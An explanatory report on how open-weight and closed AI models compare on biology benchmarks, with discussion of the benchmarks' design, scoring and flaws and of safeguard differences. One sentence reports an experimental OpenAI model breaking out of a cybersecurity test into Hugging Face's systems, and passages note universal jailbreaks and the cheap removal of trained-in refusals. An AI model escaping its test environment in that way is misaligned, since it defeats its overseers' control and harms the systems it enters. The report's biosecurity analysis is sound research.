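# The gap between open-weight and closed AI models in biological knowledge: what benchmarks show

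## Open-weight and closed models, and the question of a biology gap

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by running a calculation over a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values are set by training. Some developers publish the weights of their models, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. These are called open-weight models. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and offer access only through a website, an app or a programming interface, where they can filter and monitor use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested both kinds, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a historical lead for closed models.

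Biology is one of the subjects where that lead matters most. Current models can draft laboratory protocols and suggest why an experiment failed, which helps people developing drugs and might also help someone trying to make a biological weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several major developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices with weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all did this. Much of that protection comes from filters on the developer's servers, so a downloaded open-weight model runs without it.

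### What publishing the weights allows

The weights hold what a model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and a computer able to run them can use the model without the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives ordinary reasons for wanting this, including adapting a model to a language that commercial products neglect, tuning it for medical note-taking, keeping sensitive data in-house, and checking it for flaws. Developers routinely modify such models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告* (2026) that by late 2026 they had built more than 170,000 models on top of Alibaba's Qwen series alone. Its report drew on figures from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models.

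Small open-weight models fit on a phone or laptop, but the ones that compete with closed models are far larger. To test GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used cloud servers with data-centre chips (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with over 100 billion for 1%, according to the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技 (*过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*). People can still run the strongest open-weight models by renting the necessary machines, but doing so is expensive.

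People often loosely call open-weight models "open source". Open-source software comes with everything needed to rebuild it, but model developers seldom publish their training data or training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The distinction matters little for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model. Some developers also let customers train closed models further, but the training happens on the developer's machines and the developer can stop it.

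A developer's control over a model depends on where the model runs. Every request to a closed model passes through systems that the developer operates or has authorised, so the developer can screen it, keep a record, close the account behind it, or replace the model with a corrected version for all users at once. Anthropic screens requests to its models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut accounts down, according to an MIT Technology Review article that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this with a copy on someone else's computer. Hugging Face can take a model off its site, which will stop many casual users, but people who already have the file can keep it and pass it on, and the developer cannot make them install a fix.

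This control also hinders some legitimate users. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead, as Hall (2026) recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Biologists with legitimate questions about dangerous organisms can get similar refusals.

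### Safeguards inside the model and around it

CAISI distinguishes between model-level and system-level safeguards against misuse. Developers build model-level safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests or by keeping certain material out of its training data. System-level safeguards are separate software around the model, such as a classifier that checks each request and answer and blocks dangerous ones, or a monitor that looks for suspicious patterns in an account's activity.

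A closed model can have both layers, and its users cannot switch off either. With an open-weight model, the outer layer is optional, because the developer may publish a filter alongside the weights but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. The inner layer, the trained-in refusals, is part of the weights, so a person who can modify the weights can modify the refusals too. AISI found that basic techniques remove these refusals cheaply.

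Keeping material out of the training data may hold up better than training a model to refuse, because it leaves less for anyone to recover. A model trained to refuse still contains the material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which removing harmful examples from training data was ten times more effective against later harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, though it may also reduce some of the model's useful abilities. Developers have begun to try this. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, said it cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. That claim does not cover the model's knowledge of biology. AISI considers the early evidence for the method promising but says it is unclear how precisely it works in practice.

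Closed models can still be misused. AISI has found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of forbidden requests, in every system it has tested. But these attacks now take more effort. For two leading systems released six months apart, AISI's experts needed ten minutes to get past the biological safeguards of the first and more than seven hours for the second. A closed model's developer can also fix the weakness for all users once it learns of an attack.

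### The leading developers in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known developers of closed models. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, September 2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 among the most capable. Moonshot published the weights of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face in early November, according to *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026). It is the world's largest open-weight model by parameter count, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026).

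American companies publish weights too. 腾讯科技 lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling among the large American releases of 2026. OpenAI published two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025 but kept its flagship closed, so "open" and "closed" describe particular models better than they describe companies.

The order of the top models changes quickly. Mozilla reported that on 1 September 2026 closed models held the first four places on the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and open-weight models held the next four. By mid-October, according to the article that *Media Monitor* summarises, closed models held the top eight places on the firm's leaderboard. Such rankings combine many tests of general ability. The version that AISI used in 2025 covered mathematics, coding, reasoning and work in several languages, so a model's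 place on it is at best an indirect guide to its ability in virology.

### Knowledge, willingness and use

The worry about biology is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without one. Researchers measure this by giving one group of people a model and another group only the internet, setting both the same task, and comparing the results. These studies are slow and expensive. Most of the available evidence comes from tests of the model alone, which are easy to overinterpret.

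A model's knowledge is separate from its willingness to answer and from what a person can do with the answer. Knowledge here means getting questions right, and willingness means answering a request instead of refusing it. What a person can do with the answer depends on the person as well as the model.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show how far the first two can diverge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. The difference is well within the margin of error, so this test shows no clear gap in knowledge between the two models. CAISI also asked several models a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models in the comparison.

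For the knowledge test, CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to see the most they could do. For the sensitive questions, it left the safeguards on, as they would be for the public, and ran GLM-5.2 with no added filter, as someone hosting it privately would. This second test therefore compared filtered models with an unfiltered one, so it cannot show how much of the difference in willingness comes from training. It also scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a long, confident and wrong answer would have counted as full compliance.

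In an open-weight model, willingness to answer is also the least durable of these properties, because anyone who has the weights can change it. Knowledge is harder to add, which is a good reason to compare open-weight and closed models on knowledge, provided that refusals do not lower the scores, as they sometimes do.

A correct answer may be of little use to someone who can't tell that it is correct, or who lacks the equipment, materials or practical skill to act on it. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing laboratory work and seldom write down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says some experts argue that these obstacles still stop most novices, but it also notes that models can now supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. Experts also disagree about whether models most help beginners who could not otherwise start or trained people who would work faster.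 Knowledge tests can't settle that question. Uplift studies come closer, but for legal and safety reasons, researchers usually test a harmless task that calls for similar skills instead of the task they are worried about.

### Score gap and lag

There are two ways to measure how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. The score gap is the difference in points between the best open-weight model and the best closed model on one test at one date. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model first matching it. Suppose open-weight models first reach 50 on a test today, five months after closed models did, and the best closed model now scores 60. The score gap is 10 points and the lag is five months.

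The score gap and the lag can change independently. If closed models had passed 50 only two months ago and then risen to 60, the score gap would still be 10 points, but the lag would be two months. On a test where every leading model scores close to full marks, the score gap is very small, but this may be more because the test is too easy than because the models are equally capable.

Both measures also depend on the subject. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. That suggests a lag of about six months, or longer if another closed model reached the same level before GPT-5.2. But in hacking and computer security, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The score gaps vary even more. GLM-5.2 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 4 points on GPQA Diamond and by 36 points on a private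 test of rewriting software in another programming language. A lag measured on general ability or coding therefore cannot substitute for one measured on biology.

Three questions remain. How large is the gap between open-weight and closed models on biology tests, in points and in months? How has it changed since 2023? And since these tests mostly measure knowledge, what can we infer from the gap about the help someone intent on misuse could get from a downloadable model?

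## What the main biology tests ask and how they are scored

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed what eight AI developers had published about testing their models for biological risk. The public question sets they found most often were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Different groups built these tests for different purposes, and not all of them are scored the same way, so a ten-point gap on one can reflect a much larger difference in knowledge than the same gap on another.

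### WMDP-Bio

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a group from the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and several universities spent more than $200,000 developing it. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, had 1,520 questions in the version they describe, but later users, including Ho and Berg, work with 1,273. Each question has four options and one right answer, so a model that guesses will score about 25%.

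To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the group asked about knowledge close to the hazardous kind, such as published research that more dangerous work would build on. The topics include virology, genetic engineering, the history of biological weapons and the modified viruses used in gene therapy. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. Two more judged whether each biology question was too sensitive to publish, and the group left out those that were.

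Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with a weapon. They do not claim that a high-scoring model could help, and such a model may still be unable to put the facts together into the right sequence of steps. They also intended the test to measure "unlearning", the removal of selected knowledge from a trained model. A broad sample of facts suits that purpose well, even if few of the questions resemble what a person would ask in a laboratory.

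Human experts average 60% on the test, according to *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary co-written by an adviser to WMDP.

### LAB-Bench

FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for biology, built LAB-Bench to test whether models could be useful research assistants. It has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions, some of which FutureHouse has made public. They cover skills such as interpreting figures, working with DNA sequences and finding facts in the scientific literature. Two of its parts, ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios, cover planning and troubleshooting laboratory work.

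A protocol is the written procedure for an experiment. To make ProtocolQA, the question writers took published protocols and introduced errors by changing or omitting a step. Each question describes a result that someone following the faulty protocol might get, and the model has to choose the change that would fix the protocol. Meta used 82 of these questions for its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). AI Frontiers gives the experts' average score as 79%. Ho and Berg report that OpenAI has its own version, in which the model writes an answer instead of choosing one. OpenAI's scores may therefore not be comparable with other developers' scores.

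CloningScenarios tests knowledge of molecular cloning, the routine lab work of joining a piece of DNA to a carrier that bacteria or other cells will copy. Each question describes a cloning job, and the model usually has to reason through several steps to choose the right option.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety built the VCT to measure whether a model could give advice on why an experiment had failed. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that finding this out is a large part of laboratory work, and that people usually learn how from colleagues and from their own failures. Exam-style questions instead test whether a model can recall facts.

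SecureBio recruited virologists, many of them at a conference of the American Society for Virology. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions based on their own experiments. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio also dropped any question that people outside the field could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image, such as a photograph of cells, and 101 are text only.

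The questions concern virology methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses. SecureBio left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of material that it considered too hazardous. It points out that the VCT does not measure how dangerous a model is, since virologists use all its techniques every day for beneficial research. Only example questions are public. Participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had to agree not to share the VCT questions they were given.

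Expert virologists averaged 22.1%. They could use the internet, and SecureBio gave each of them only questions in specialities they had named as their own. None of them had helped write or review the questions they answered. This baseline is unusually demanding for the models, which had to answer questions from every speciality. Their average is also very low for people working in their own field, partly because of how SecureBio scores the test.

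### All-or-nothing scoring

SecureBio recommends a format called multiple response, which it also used to test the experts. The model is given a scenario followed by several statements, and it gets marks for the question only if it selects all of the true statements and none of the false ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which reports VCT results for a language model called Beam, gives the number of statements as four to ten.

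A question with five true-or-false statements has 2⁵ = 32 possible answers. If at least one statement must be true, 31 remain, and a random guess among them will be right about 3% of the time.

Now suppose that a model judges each statement correctly 80% of the time and that its mistakes on different statements are independent. The chance that it gets all five right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For a model that is right about 90% of statements, the chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The models differ by 10 points on individual statements but by 26 points on the test. With more statements per question, scores fall further:

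| Accuracy on each statement | Score with 4 statements | Score with 5 statements | Score with 10 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 8% | 1% |
| 70% | 24% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 41% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 66% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 81% | 77% | 60% |

This can distort comparisons over time. If open-weight models were always exactly 10 points behind closed models on individual statements, the gap on five-statement questions would be 9 points when the models were at 60% and 70%, and 26 points when they were at 80% and 90%. Someone looking only at the test scores would conclude that the open-weight models were falling behind.

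In practice, mistakes on the same question are not independent. A model that misunderstands the scenario will probably get several statements wrong, and one that understands it may well get them all right. This makes scores higher than those in the table and the distortion smaller. If a model got either every statement in a question right or every one wrong, a 10-point difference on statements would also be a 10-point difference in score. The true effect on VCT lies between these two cases, so the table is only an illustration.

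The experts' score is also better than it looks. If every question had five independent statements, 22.1% would correspond to being right about roughly 74% of them. By the same reasoning, the 61% that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored in late 2026 would correspond to about 91%.

The lag in months avoids this problem, because it compares the dates at which models reach the same score, however the marks are awarded.

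The question format also affects the results. Ho and Berg compared figures in the original VCT paper and found that models do better when they choose a single right answer, or write their own, than when they have to select every true statement. Developers don't all use the same questions, either. Meta gave all the models in its comparison just the 101 text-only questions, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a full set of 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Comparing VCT scores from different developers therefore requires checking the format and the set of questions each one used.

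### SecureBio's companion tests

SecureBio has since made three more tests, all text only. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test are modelled on the VCT. The first covers practical work with a few groups of human viruses that an expert panel considered especially open to misuse. The second covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, so it is the least specific to dangerous work. Comparing a model's scores on the two could help show whether it is weak in biology generally or only in the more sensitive parts, as might happen if its developer had removed certain material from the training data.

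World Class Bio is meant to be much harder. Its 96 questions call for knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, some of it unpublished. The model writes an answer instead of choosing from options, and a grader checks it against a list of points it must include and others it must not. Experts score under 15%, according to Donoughe and Mueller in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*.

Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe all three tests as non-public. Keeping the questions private makes it harder for outsiders to judge their quality, but it also makes models less likely to have seen them during training.

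SecureBio often reports a model's score as a percentile among individual experts. These percentiles need some care because experts usually answer only some of the questions, and occasionally very few. For example, SecureBio reports that in its tests OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat every expert but one on World Class Bio, and that expert had answered only two questions.

SecureBio has also updated the VCT. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the new version, VCT-v2, as more resistant to shortcuts, meaning ways to find the right answer without the knowledge the question is supposed to test.

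### Shortcuts and contamination

WMDP-Bio has a serious problem with shortcuts, which let a model answer questions correctly without knowing the biology. People who write multiple-choice questions often make the right answer longer than the wrong ones, because it needs more qualification to be strictly correct. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, not far below the expert average.

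They then gave three open-weight models the four options without the question. The models scored 55%, 51% and 50%, about twice what they would get by guessing. On 405 questions, 32% of the total, all three models chose the right answer. Random guessing would have produced only about 20 such questions.

Knowledge of biology can explain some of this, because sometimes only one of the options is a true statement, and a model that knows the subject can pick it out without seeing the question. But O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on data with text about WMDP-Bio's subjects removed. It still got 49% of those 405 questions right, compared with 35% of the other 868. A difference that large is hard to explain by knowledge of the subject, since the model should have had very little.

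A separate problem is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes questions or answers from the test, so that the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. WMDP has been public since March 2024, and any developer that has collected text from the web since then may have included it by accident. Contamination could skew a comparison in favor of either open-weight or closed models, depending on whose training data contains more of the test, and few developers publish enough about their data for outsiders to check.

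Having seen WMDP's questions in training does not explain how the models scored when shown only the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately included Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model whose training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out, and it scored highest of the three models.

Every open-weight model they tested did worse once they removed the 405 questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, fell from 72% on the full set to 65% on the remaining 868. They also tried a version with 1,076 questions that never presents the answer options together. They measured the probability the model assigned to each possible answer separately and counted the most likely one as its choice. Llama scored 46% on this version.

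The changes can also affect which model scores higher. On the full WMDP-Bio, Google's Gemma-3 4B scored 61% and O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 53%, but both scored 36% when the options were hidden. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct led Tulu-3 8B by 3 points on the full set but trailed it by almost 4 with the options hidden. Hiding the options makes the test harder in ways unrelated to biology, so these results are not necessarily more accurate than the originals. But a difference of a few points on WMDP-Bio could easily come from skill at multiple-choice tests.

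These were all small models, and the leading ones have far more biological knowledge. A model that can answer nearly every question from knowledge gains little from shortcuts. The problem therefore matters most when comparing older or smaller models, because shortcuts can change their scores substantially.

ProtocolQA has a related weakness. Its questions come from published protocols, so a model may notice the error because it read the correct version during training. The VCT should be better protected, because its makers removed questions that a web search could answer and because it has no single right option to find by elimination. Clues in the wording of a statement could still help, which is presumably one reason for VCT-v2.

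So far, results on VCT-v2 give little sign that shortcuts had greatly inflated VCT scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored roughly three points lower on each. If these models had relied heavily on shortcuts, their scores should have dropped on VCT-v2, which resists them. But a drop could have been hidden if the VCT-v2 questions were otherwise easier, and the comparison covers only two models from the same developer.

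### Do the questions resemble real work?

Ho and Berg have a more basic objection to WMDP and LAB-Bench. They say many WMDP questions read like a science quiz and have little connection with what a person would need to do in a laboratory. They suggest this is because WMDP's makers were mainly interested in unlearning.

Li and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They never meant WMDP to measure dangerous ability directly, and they tested whether its public questions were a fair stand-in for more dangerous ones. They gave two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, 122 questions that they had left out of WMDP-Bio because they thought them too sensitive to publish. Each model scored about the same on these as on the public questions. Scores on the two sets also fell together after the researchers used unlearning to remove much of the models' knowledge.

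This is good evidence that the public questions can be used in place of the private ones. It doesn't answer Ho and Berg's objection, because the private questions were also multiple-choice and came from the same project. A model could do equally well on both sets and still be little help to someone whose experiment keeps failing. AI Frontiers accepts that WMDP concentrates on theory, and argues that the VCT covers what it leaves out.

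The criticism of ProtocolQA is that its errors are artificial. FutureHouse created them by changing or deleting a step, and it isn't clear that people make similar mistakes in laboratories. Ho and Berg add that a person with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol, since it is public. Both points seem right, but they are objections to using ProtocolQA to measure risk. Ho and Berg say that LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA, was not designed to measure dangerous abilities. AI developers later started using it that way.

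Both criticisms also matter less for comparing models than for judging danger. A test can show that one model knows more biology than another without resembling the making of a weapon. It would have to resemble real laboratory work much more closely to show what that difference would mean for a person using the models.

Ho and Berg think the VCT is considerably more informative than the other two tests because it is difficult and is meant to test tacit knowledge, but they are reluctant to conclude from any test of this kind that a model would help an amateur. A common objection is that a person must already know a good deal of virology to ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly accepts this but replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, which is where the VCT starts. That is plausible, but the test can't confirm it because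 SecureBio writes the scenarios, whereas a beginner would have to notice that something had gone wrong and describe it accurately.

The VCT's answers are also open to some doubt. Each is what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio was surprised by how often other experts did not reach the same answer. It thinks models do well because they have learned the views of many specialists. If so, the VCT tests whether a model can identify what virologists generally believe, which is usually but not always what would work. SecureBio also found a few cases in which models consistently gave a different answer from the official one, and the models may have been right.

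### Which tests still separate the leading models

A test is saturated when the leading models all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. The practical maximum is usually below 100% because some official answers are wrong or debatable.

By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated. Justen's *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* followed 27 models over three years and found that the best had overtaken human experts on several of the hardest biology tests. WMDP-Bio is still useful for comparing small models, and O'Brien and colleagues chose it for that purpose. For the strongest models of late 2026, a tie on WMDP-Bio or ProtocolQA is very weak evidence that their knowledge of biology is equal.

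A model can beat the experts on a test without saturating it, though people sometimes confuse the two. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it described the VCT as saturated because the model had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake. The top score at the time was 43.8%, which could be the highest possible score only if more than half of the official answers were unusable.

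Later results proved them right. The best VCT score has kept rising, to about 61%, which still seems to leave room for improvement. SecureBio's other tests also had room in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored 65% on the Human Pathogen test, 56% on the Molecular Biology test and 53% on World Class Bio. In SecureBio's latest results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly higher than its predecessor on the Human Pathogen test but lower on the other two. Models that tie on WMDP-Bio can therefore still differ on these tests, and their ranking can vary from test to test.

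Small differences may be due to chance even here. One question on the VCT is worth about 0.3 points, so a three-point lead amounts to about ten questions. If SecureBio had collected a different 322 questions of the same kind, a score near 60% could easily have been two or three points higher or lower. With only 82 questions, as in Meta's version of ProtocolQA, a score near 80% could have moved by four or five points. Two models that answer the same questions share some of this luck, so the difference between their scores is more reliable than either score. SecureBio also runs every model with the same settings and publishes the scores on a dashboard, so its figures are easier to compare than those developers report themselves.

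The VCT will presumably saturate too, and a replacement may be hard to write. Donoughe, who led SecureBio's work on AI until 2026, argues that experts cannot supply reliable answers once models know more than the experts do. SecureBio is therefore working on questions where a model must predict the result of a new experiment, so that the answer comes from the experiment.

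## Scores of open and closed models on biology tests, 2023 to 2026

In late 2026 the best open-weight models score within about five points of the best closed models on SecureBio's tests of virology, human pathogens and molecular biology. They are about 20 points behind on World Class Bio, which tests much rarer knowledge. These gaps are approximate because they usually have to be calculated by subtracting one organisation's result from another's. SecureBio's written reports give exact scores mainly for closed models, and the widest comparison of open-weight models includes no closed ones.

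### The first comparisons, on WMDP

When Li and colleagues introduced WMDP in 2024, they tested two open-weight models and one closed model, all from 2023. Their unlearning experiments needed models whose weights they could change, so they picked Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, which were among the strongest open-weight models at 7 and 34 billion parameters. They added OpenAI's GPT-4 to show roughly how high a score could go. On WMDP-Bio, GPT-4 scored 81.6%, Yi-34B 76.3% and Zephyr-7B 65.5%, all above the human expert average of 60%.

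The score gap was therefore about five points, or less if a larger open-weight model would have done better than Yi-34B. Li and colleagues scored the open-weight models by counting whichever of the letters A, B, C and D each model gave the highest probability as its answer. Refusals could not lower these scores, because the models were not asked to write an answer.

They also used MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects. GPT-4 led Yi-34B by 10.5 points on MMLU as a whole, but by only 5.7 on its college biology questions and 1.6 on its virology questions. The virology questions are probably flawed, so the small gap doesn't show that Yi-34B knew almost as much virology as GPT-4. GPT-4 got only 58% of them right, compared with 94% of the college biology questions, and Zephyr-7B, a far weaker model, was close behind with 52%. Some of the virology questions may have wrong official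 answers or ask for details that hardly anyone would know. WMDP-Bio separated the same three models much more clearly, so its five-point gap is better evidence.

### 2025: level on WMDP, apart on virology

Justen ran 27 models, released between November 2022 and April 2025, ten times each on eight biology tests. Over that period the top score on the text-only part of the VCT more than quadrupled. On the biology parts of WMDP and MMLU, scores levelled off well short of 100%, which Justen took as a sign of saturation and of errors in the official answers.

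Closed models made the early progress on the VCT. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that collects published scores, GPT-4o scored 19% in May 2024, slightly below the expert virologists' average of 22.1%. OpenAI's o1 scored 35% in December 2024, and its o3 scored 44% in April 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48% in November 2025.

LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* page lists a score that does not fit this sequence, 61.0% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, a closed model from xAI. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, and that was the highest score SecureBio had recorded for any leading model. Either SecureBio had not tested that version of Grok, or xAI used a different set of questions or an easier format. Since it is unclear which explanation is right, it is safer not to treat 61% as the closed-model record for 2025.

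The most detailed results from this period for open-weight models are in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, published in May 2026. It compares Code World Model (CWM), which was built for programming, with three much larger models from 2025: Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models. The report includes no closed models.

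Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% on WMDP-Bio and gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3%. AI Frontiers reports a score of about 87% for the closed model o1, so the gap on this test had shrunk from five points to less than one.

On the 101 text-only VCT questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% and Llama 4 Maverick 27.3%, although the two had tied on WMDP-Bio. With so few questions, Meta's margins of error are about eight points either way, so much of that gap could be luck. But gpt-oss-120b also led by 9 points on SecureBio's Human Pathogen test, by 6 on its Molecular Biology test and by 9 on BioLP-Bench. BioLP-Bench is a public test in which a model must find the mistake that would ruin a laboratory protocol while ignoring harmless changes. Its margins of error are only about three points, and the two models' ranges do not overlap. So gpt-oss-120b was very probably better at practical biology, and WMDP-Bio could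 not detect the difference.

WMDP-Bio also misses differences between open-weight and closed models. Llama 4 Maverick and o3 both came out in April 2025, and Llama 4 Maverick scored about 16 points lower than o3 on the VCT, yet WMDP-Bio scores suggested that open-weight models had caught up.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August narrowed the VCT gap to about three points, measured against o3's 43.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 would have widened it to about seven points in November, unless a newer open-weight model had outscored gpt-oss-120b by then. Both gaps are approximate because the closed models' scores cover the whole test, while Meta's scores cover only the questions without images. Meta also left out DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, one of which may have been better than gpt-oss-120b.

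Meta also compared four open-weight models on the BioKnowledge Proxy, a test it built with Frontier Design Group and outside experts. Its questions cover practical work with organisms that resemble dangerous ones but are less harmful. The models scored between 69.5% and 76.5% on 200 questions with a single right answer, and between 28.7% and 42.2% on 100 questions with several right answers. CWM trailed gpt-oss-120b by 7 points on the first part and by 13.5 on the second. The larger gap on the second part is consistent with all-or-nothing marking, which should magnify a modest difference in knowledge, although the two parts also use different questions.

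Meta's other test, the BioProtocol Proxy, has 400 questions about correcting and completing protocols. Qwen3-Coder came first with 51.0% and gpt-oss-120b scored 50.3%, which is effectively a tie because the margins of error are nearly five points. Qwen3-Coder had been 15 points behind on the VCT, so a ranking can depend heavily on the choice of test. On LAB-Bench, all four models scored below human experts except on LitQA, which tests finding facts in research papers. They did well on LitQA once Meta let them search a collection of the papers.

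### 2026: the results on SecureBio's tests

Closed models kept improving on the VCT in 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-6.2 Astra reached about 61% in November, and SecureBio places Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at a similar level. OpenAI switched off its system-level biology filters for SecureBio's tests of its models, so those filters did not lower the scores.

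SecureBio also combines the results on its dashboard into a single Bio Capabilities Index. The dashboard covers models from nine companies over more than three years. The index is useful for following the general trend, but it can hide differences between tests, which were large in 2026.

The broadest set of open-weight results comes from Reflection AI, an American company that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in late 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam with 12 other open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max from China, and Nemotron 3 Ultra, Inkling and gpt-oss-120b from the United States. Reflection ran each model on each test three times at its highest reasoning effort, without web search or other tools for the knowledge questions.

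**Virology.** Reflection used the 107 text-only questions of VCT-v2, the updated version of the test. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, Inkling 55.5%, Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52%, and Kimi K3 50.5%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on VCT-v2, which suggests a gap of around five points between it and GLM-5.2.

That estimate could be too high or too low. GPT-6.2 Astra's score includes the questions with images. If it does worse on those than on the others, it would score above 61% on the questions Reflection used, and the gap would be larger. GLM-5.2's score is based on only 107 questions, so it could easily have been five points higher or lower. The results are consistent with a tie and with a gap of ten points or more.

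Newer models did not always score higher. Kimi K3 scored the same as the older Kimi K2.6, and GLM-5.3 scored below GLM-5.2. So general improvements between versions do not reliably carry over to virology, at least on a test this short.

Beam led the 13 models on the Human Pathogen test with 61%. GLM-5.2 scored 60.7%, and Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max all scored 60%. One point on this test is one question, so the order of these five means very little. The weakest model scored 48.3%, about the same as the best of the four in Meta's comparison. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% in April, almost four points above Beam. GPT-5.6 Sol set records on SecureBio's other three tests but not on this one.

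**Molecular biology.** Open-weight models came closest to closed models on this test, but the small gap depends on two models, Kimi K3 (59.3%) and Qwen 3.8 Max (59%). Both scored above GPT-5.5's 56.2% in April and about a point below GPT-5.6 Sol. Most other open-weight models scored much lower. Five scored around 52%, Beam scored 48.5%, and the lowest scored 43.2%.

Kimi K3 scored three points higher than GPT-5.5 on molecular biology and almost five points lower on pathogens. This slightly resembles the pattern that removing sensitive training data might produce. Beam scored lower than GPT-5.5 on both, by about eight points on molecular biology and four on pathogens. Differences of this size could be due to chance on tests of 100 and 200 questions, and a model that scores 60% on the Human Pathogen test still has much of the relevant knowledge.

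**Rare specialist knowledge.** World Class Bio shows by far the largest gap. Kimi K3 scored 47.9% and Qwen 3.8 Max 43.4%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%. Several older closed models also scored higher than Kimi K3. SecureBio reports 53.2% for GPT-5.5 in its April test, 56.2% for GPT-5.2 and 57.2% for GPT-5.4, but the last two scores exclude the questions each model refused to answer, about 16% of the total.

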